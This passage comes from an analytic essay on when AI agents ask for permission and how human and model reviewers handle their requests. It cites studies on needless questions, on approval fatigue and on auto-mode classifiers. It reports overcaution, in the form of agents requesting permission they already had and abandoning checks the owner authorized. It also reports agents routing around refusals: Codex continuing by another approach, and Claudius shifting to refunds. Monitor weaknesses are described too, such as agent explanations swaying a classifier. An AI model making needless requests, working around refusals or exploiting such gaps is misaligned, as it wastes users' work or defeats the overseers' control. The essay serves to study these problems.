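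On the same 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its runs, but each question helped less than half as much as one of Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.2 benefited from asking on a set of coding tasks, where it asked in 81% of runs and solved 91% of the tasks, compared with 69% when it couldn't ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs there and solved 79% with or without the option to ask. If an operator had responded to the first result by adding friction, such as a note about a busy executive, it might have prevented many useful questions from GPT-5.2 on the coding tasks, but few from Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked.

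Making an agent plan first did not improve its questions much either. When Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on simulated office work, it asked about 2.0 questions per run if it had to write a plan and 1.3 if it did not. It solved 37% of tasks with the plan and 40% without, and reached about the same share of checkpoints. Models in *OVERACT* also requested more when they had to explain their planned calls.

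### Asking for consent

Experimenters can measure the value of asking for a missing fact by withholding the answer. The value of asking for permission is harder to measure, because an agent can complete a task perfectly and still do something the user didn't want. Pochampally (2026) compared models' decisions with those of three computer-science students in *DelegationBench*, a test with 156 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent could move a thumbnail to the Trash or delete it permanently.

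Models asked when a written rule required it. Pochampally tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on cases where a rule determined whether they should act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two types of case, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were needless questions, prompted by details the rule did not mention, such as a legal hold.

Without a rule, the ten models in the main test were much less selective about when they held back. GPT-5.6 Sol held back in 45% of the scenarios where most of the students would have, and in 19% of those where most would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite held back in 80% and 29%. Their d′, a signal-detection measure of how well they distinguished the two kinds of scenario, was about 0.7 and 1.4, respectively. Both did better than chance, but a general instruction to ask less often would make either model drop many of the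 requests the students wanted. The students themselves agreed only moderately, so some of these scenarios have no clear right answer.

The models responded to some of the features that ought to matter. In matched pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the action could be undone, they acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when it could not. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed most with the students, but its rate of acting did not change in any of the 12 pairs that varied how serious a mistake would be.

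### Agents ask less when they do the work

In all of those decisions, the model only had to judge an action. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a structured way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
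| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |

A model that chooses its own action might have a good reason to ask less, because it can pick a safer action that needs no permission, but this probably explains only part of the fall in requests. The models used the tool from the original scenario in 60% to 84% of attempts, and two reviewers judged that about 95% of a sample of those calls did what the scenario had proposed. The task instructions also never mentioned permission, whereas the judging test listed it as one of four options. Because several things changed at once, the experiment can't separate these causes. Still, an operator who tests an agent by showing it proposed actions should expect fewer requests in real work than in the test.

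Pochampally then replied to the agents' questions with a fixed approval. After 117 of the 120 questions that a plain yes fully answered, the agent took the action, so at most three of those conversations can have ended with the agent asking for the same permission again.

Another 107 questions needed more than a yes. Some offered the user an alternative, some asked about timing, and some mixed a request for permission with a request for information. Users could not have answered nearly half of these agents' questions with a two-button approval card like GitLab's. Only 65 of the 107 questions led to the action after the approval.

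### A precise rule in place of a vague one

Agents can also ask for permission they already have. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, traced many such requests to one sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," which didn't specify the actions.

Chu's agents updated customer records, published reports and changed code. Each task came with a record of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval, so the software could check whether a request was necessary. Chu replaced the vague sentence with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, attempted the same tasks with the original sentence and with the replacement, for 1,920 runs per version.

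| Runs with at least one such request | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission the agent didn't need | 278 | 112 |
| Permission the agent needed | 1,030 | 1,015 |

After the change, 166 fewer runs included needless requests, while only 15 fewer included necessary ones. If the new sentence had merely made the agents more reluctant to ask, necessary requests would have fallen by much more. The agents did not take significantly more unauthorized actions. Chu repeated the comparison on 60 new kinds of task, with 3,840 runs per version. The number of runs with necessary requests again barely changed (2,205 and 2,199), and the number of successful runs rose from 2,771 to 2,866.

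The vague sentence also had a delayed effect. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Some agents wrote in the summary that an action needed approval when it didn't, often after guessing this in their earlier reasoning. This was uncommon, but an agent that continued from such a summary usually stopped to ask. Chu reran these cases with the false sentence changed.

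| What the summary contained | Asked for confirmation, original tasks | Asked for confirmation, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The false restriction | 98% | 85% |
| Neutral filler in its place | 59% | 80% |
| The true permission in its place | 2% | 29% |

Deleting a false restriction helped much less than stating what the agent was allowed to do. On the new tasks, the deletion had no significant effect, mainly because many agents had been asking about the wrong target and still didn't know the right one, which the stated permission named. Stating the permission was not a complete remedy, though, since runs that broke a rule rose from 8 to 18 out of 148.

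The precise sentence worked because every necessary approval was written down somewhere in the task. In a company where some approvals are customary but unwritten, the same sentence could stop agents from making requests that people expect. Chu did not test that situation or any large commercial model.

### When a notice outweighs the owner's permission

Agents may also hold back because of a rule that doesn't apply to them. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to log in to a server and check how full its disk was. When they connected, they saw a notice that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect. The login worked and the notice blocked nothing, so any effect it had was deterrence.

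The agents withdrew in all 12 runs when they had heard nothing from the owner. In another condition, the instructions said the owner had authorized the check.

| Agent | Withdrew, no authorization | Withdrew, owner had authorized the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-4o mostly distinguished the two situations. The other two agents abandoned work that the owner wanted done, which is how general suppression would appear in a single task. There were so few runs that the true rates could be quite different, and the OpenAI models are old.

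Munirathinam sees some merit in Claude Code's caution. The agent treated the notice it had read on the server as more authoritative than a claim of authorization in its instructions. An attacker could write such a claim too, and an agent that always believed it would be easy to misuse. This leaves the operator with an agent that can't tell true authorization from false. A permission that software can verify would help, while a more strongly worded instruction might only make the agent easier to fool.

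In a larger test with 20 runs per model, the share of agents that withdrew on seeing the prohibition ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs where it saw a milder notice that asked it to slow down or only warned it. So the agents were responding to what the notice said, not just to its presence.

### When to search and when to ask

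Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model when an agent that lacks a fact should look for it before asking a person. In their model, a task is finished once the agent has the missing fact and has done any other work. In each period, the agent can either search its records or do other work. It can send the person a question at any time, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

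Suppose the penalty is 1 unit for each period before the task is finished, 0.1 for a search, 1 for sending a question, and another 1 for the person's time to answer it. The person is available in half of all periods. The records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and one search shows whether they do.

An agent with no other work should search first. The search takes one period and costs 1.1 in total. It fails half the time, and the agent then has to ask, which costs 1 for sending the question, 2 for the average wait and 1 for the answer. The expected cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. Asking first costs 3.3, because the agent often sends a question it could have avoided.

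| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has one period of other work to do, it should ask first, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas a search would delay it. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, but the total cost is lower. An agent that asks more often may be using the person's time better.

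If the agent could not withdraw a question, asking would mean giving up the search. Asking first would then cost 4.0 in the second row, and the agent would go back to searching first. An interface that lets agents withdraw questions can therefore lead to more questions and still save money.

Charging an agent for questions leads it to search more before asking. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent should ask immediately if sending a question costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search at a cost of 3, after three at 8, and after six at 60. Once it has paid the charge, it should stop searching after five failures, so at 60 it makes the sixth search only to avoid the charge. This extra searching is wasted if the charge is higher than the real cost of an interruption.

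### What a question costs other agents

When several agents share one person, answering one agent delays the others. For example, two agents might both be unable to continue until the person answers, with each period of delay losing 4 units of value for one agent and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. The person should answer the more urgent agent first, and sharing the person then loses 2 units on average. Nothing is lost this way when only one agent needs an answer, and a flat fee per question can't reflect that difference.

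Wang and colleagues built a rule that penalizes this congestion and compared it with simpler rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its costs were on average 18% lower than those of always asking, and 29% lower than those of searching once and then asking. It did only 1.1% better than a rule under which each agent considered just its own costs, but that advantage grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

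They also had OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks that required finding a delivery deadline. When the person was seldom available and searches were expensive, the congestion rule reduced the number of questions per set of four tasks from 4.0 to 3.0 and the average cost from 46.6 to 40.3. Results varied widely across the ten sets. The rule, not the language model, decided when to ask, so the test shows how much good coordination could save but not whether agents would respond to the same charge themselves.

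### When to hold questions for a batch

In this model, the person answers at most one question per period. Wang and colleagues leave sessions in which people answer several at once to later work. Such sessions could save time. For example, if each interruption takes away 10 minutes of concentration and each answer takes 2 minutes, handling three questions together takes 16 minutes instead of 36.

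But batching requires the agent to hold the early questions. If the three arise 15 minutes apart, the first waits 30 minutes and the second 15, for a total of 45. If a minute of delay to the task matters as much as 0.2 minutes of the person's time, the wait is equivalent to 9 minutes of their time, and batching is worthwhile. If it matters as much as a full minute, the wait is equivalent to 45 minutes, and the agent should ask each question as it arises. An agent can usually hold its questions if it has other work to do, but usually not if it is stuck. Batching also saves less if the answer to the first question would have made the others unnecessary.

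Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was running several together in a way that is hard to answer completely. An agent could instead number the questions in a batch, which would still interrupt the person only once.

### The missing test of delay

None of these five studies isolates the effect of delay on a model's own decision to ask. The study with the busy executive also included advice about what to ask, and in the purchasing tasks a fixed rule made the decision. Munirathinam used a notice to ask agents to slow down. It had no measurable effect, but it didn't make them wait, and the task often needed only a single command.

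In theory, longer waits can lead an agent to ask more questions rather than fewer. An example is the earlier agent with no other work, when the chance that the records contain the fact is 44% instead of 50%. If the person is available half the time, searching first has a lower cost (3.34) than asking first (3.39). If the person is available only a quarter of the time, asking first has the lower cost (4.43, compared with 4.46 for searching first), because the question is already waiting when the person becomes free.

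A suitable test could reuse Pu and colleagues' tasks, in which the essential details are known. The instructions would differ only in whether they say replies take one minute, 30 minutes or four hours. A simulated clock would add the time to every tool result, so nobody would have to wait. The experimenters would also vary how waiting affects the task.

| Situation | Effect of a longer wait on an agent that weighs costs well |
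|---|---|
| No deadline and no cost of finishing late | None |
| A deadline, and the agent must stop while it waits | Fewer questions, with the essential ones kept |
| A deadline, and the agent has other work to do | Few questions lost, but the agent asks earlier |
| Records to search while it waits | Sometimes an earlier question |

A change in the first row would mean that the model had learned to avoid waiting even when waiting has no downside. Some runs should leave the delay out of the instructions and let the agent discover it from the clock after its first question. Tasks with two missing details would then test whether a slow first reply deters the agent from asking a second question.

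It would again take almost 400 runs per condition to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of runs where the agent asks a question. Runs where the agent cannot ask would show how much the deterred questions would have helped. If the delay reduced questions about essential details as much as questions about details the agent could work out, it would be discouraging questions in general.

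## What reviewers do with requests, in experiments and in deployed systems

In the earlier example of expected refusals, the agent gained 2 units when reviewers approved a poor request and lost 1 unit with every attempt, so poor requests leave it worse off on average only if reviewers approve fewer than half of them. Reviewers who approve more than half may still stop some bad actions, but they give the agent no reason to stop making poor requests.

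### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Neither figure shows whether users refuse the right requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second lets about 29 of the bad ones through. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less attentive or that newer models propose fewer bad actions.

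Users reject far more of Claude's plans (39%) than of its individual requests (3%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan arrives once and shows how the agent intends to do the whole task. But users may also reject a plan just because they want changes before work starts, and plans may be bad more often than individual requests are.

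Many users have also stopped reviewing individual requests, removing the friction that review imposed on them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule broad enough to let practically any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

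### Whether people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic tested reviewers with planted requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

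The testers refused 13.6% of the commands. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases it allowed one that the tester refused.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering many of them. Differences between testers could also explain some of the decline, because those who click through quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner.

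The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this test, so their d′ (how well they distinguished good requests from bad ones) is unknown. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8, so they had some ability to recognise danger. They still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, a poor request in the example gains the agent 0.7 units on average, so the agent would keep making it.

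Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It also reported that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

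The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that auto mode users at companies that have adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This difference could arise even if auto mode had no effect. Suppose heavy users submit 12 pull requests a week and light users submit 8, whichever mode they use. If 75% of auto mode users and 20% of other users are heavy users, the two groups average 11 and 8.8 pull requests, a 25% difference. Anthropic could estimate the real effect by making auto mode the default for a random half of accounts. Even then, counting pull requests would not show whether the extra code was useful.

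### Giving reviewers better information

People may approve bad requests because the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong with them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

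Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The most complete interface showed the wording of the user's original restriction, where the file came from, and the combined effect of the agent's steps, but not whether that effect broke the restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
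|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

The d′ column, calculated from the approval rates, rises because reviewers with more information distinguished the two kinds of request better. They also became more reluctant to approve anything, so they approved fewer legitimate requests too. Between the first and last rows, reviewers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests out of 120 and 7 fewer legitimate ones.

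Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Organising it did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either of the last two interfaces.

The benefit also depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in the study. Moving from the short description to the most complete interface would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals, but cause about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and add nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or medical records, but probably not for edits to a draft. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may pay less attention than the study's volunteers.

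### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do, instead of approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the two approaches in a preregistered experiment. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond it.

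People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and let 94.1% of the required ones through, for a d′ of about 1.8. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. There were only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. In the earlier example, an agent facing these reviewers would lose 0.2 units on average by making a poor request, so it would have a slight reason not to make one.

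Some of the excess actions may also have been welcome. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only 39.6% of the excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

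This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful here. The rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Without these recruits, the gap in blocking was slightly larger, at 25 points.

### How developers ration their attention

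Developers say they give some requests much more attention than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more closely, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Reading selectively saves time and lets little harm through if they judge risk well, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes one such case. A command that runs a script can also hide harm, because the prompt shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

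A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Software that learns from past clicks could permanently grant a permission that a tired user approved out of habit. These answers are self-reports from volunteers, who may overestimate how carefully they read.

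Incident reports also suggest that people turn prompts off or can't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, the actions went ahead without a prompt, in some cases because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Incident reports leave out the times review worked, so they can't show how often it fails.

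If reviewers tire, an operator may catch more bad actions by asking them about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the software asks about all 200 and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, the reviewer catches 0.8 of them on average. If it asks only about the 40 most suspicious, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 1.4 on average.

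That result depends on the filter. If the 40 actions included only 4 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch 0.7, slightly fewer than by reviewing everything.

### When the reviewer is a model

A model reviewer doesn't tire, but it can still block legitimate requests and miss ones it should refuse. When Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode's classifier, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

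In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

The share of sessions with a denial doesn't show whether the denials were right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a denial even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

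The classifier's design is relevant to whether agents should have to justify their requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving a bad action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier tool calls, the classifier did worse on the 52 real cases. Because Anthropic added both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the decline the explanations caused. Most of Ramp's controller models showed a similar weakness when they followed bad advice from a supposed colleague.

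Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for. To judge a request, the classifier needed information about what the user wanted, but not the agent's reasons.

Evidence about what an action will do may help reviewers more than reasons for it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested model reviewers on 102 tasks in which a command would damage the user's files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code behind the command. Reviewers given only the request and the command have almost no way to tell the twins apart.

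Wu and colleagues' own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no evidence of the command's effects. When the software first ran the command in a closed-off copy of the workspace and reported what had changed, the reviewer blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe twins. When the model was asked to predict the effects instead, it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the improvement in selectivity came from observing the effects.

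In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's auto mode blocked few commands in either group, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the danger was visible in the text of the command. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as its classifier, so the result may not apply to the version Anthropic's customers use. They designed both the tasks and the reviewer that performed best, and they did not test that reviewer against anyone trying to evade it.

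### What agents do after a refusal

An agent may make a refused request again in another form. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Wu and colleagues give an example where the user would want this displacement. An agent tried to update a database with a command that would also have deleted three tables. After the reviewer blocked the command and explained why, the agent made a backup and ran only the update.

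One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought Codex had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with them. In a log, this could look like deterrence because the requests stopped.

Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. An agent told "don't read my password file" can still look for the password elsewhere, which "don't do anything that needs my password" would rule out. Without that distinction, an agent may learn only which wording or command to avoid.

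None of these experiments measures deterrence directly. Yan used a scripted agent, and Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers a fixed set of requests. In a separate test of an automatic gate on two small models, Hossain and colleagues replayed the same steps with and without the gate up to the first critical request, so the number of unsafe proposals was the same by design and the models could not learn what the gate would refuse.

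### A shop with a supervising agent

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a longer trial in which one agent needed another's approval. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff and had been giving too many discounts and free items. In the second phase of the experiment, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, added another agent as chief executive, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

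| After the chief executive arrived | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The chief executive approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and denied more than 100, so refusals alone probably can't explain an 80% fall in discounts. Claudius may have made fewer requests because it now had to ask (deterrence), and it may also have given customers refunds and credits instead of discounts (displacement).

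Displacement could have made the shop worse off, because a discount gives up part of a sale's revenue, while a refund or store credit gives up all of it. Anthropic doesn't report the real amounts, but suppose the shop had given 100 discounts of $3, 10 refunds of $15 and 10 credits of $15, for a total of $600. After the changes in the table, it would give 20 discounts, 30 refunds and 20 credits, for a total of $810. An operator who counted only discounts would see a large improvement. The shop was also growing, so some of the additional refunds may reflect more sales.

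The chief executive was a poor reviewer partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concludes that the chief executive wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance.

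Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Previously, Claudius had tended to promise low prices and fast delivery without checking. After the change, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The checks added friction to each sale, but they gave Claudius better information before it decided, whereas the approval rule sent its decisions to a reviewer that usually approved them.

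The trial can't show how much either change achieved, because there was no control group and no clear boundary between the two phases. During the same period, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewrote the agents' instructions, showed Claudius what it had paid for its stock, and let it collect payment before ordering. The customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. Any of these could have reduced the discounts or improved the profits. To isolate the effects of the chief executive and the required checks, Anthropic could have run several shops with the same model and tools, and given only some of them one or the other.
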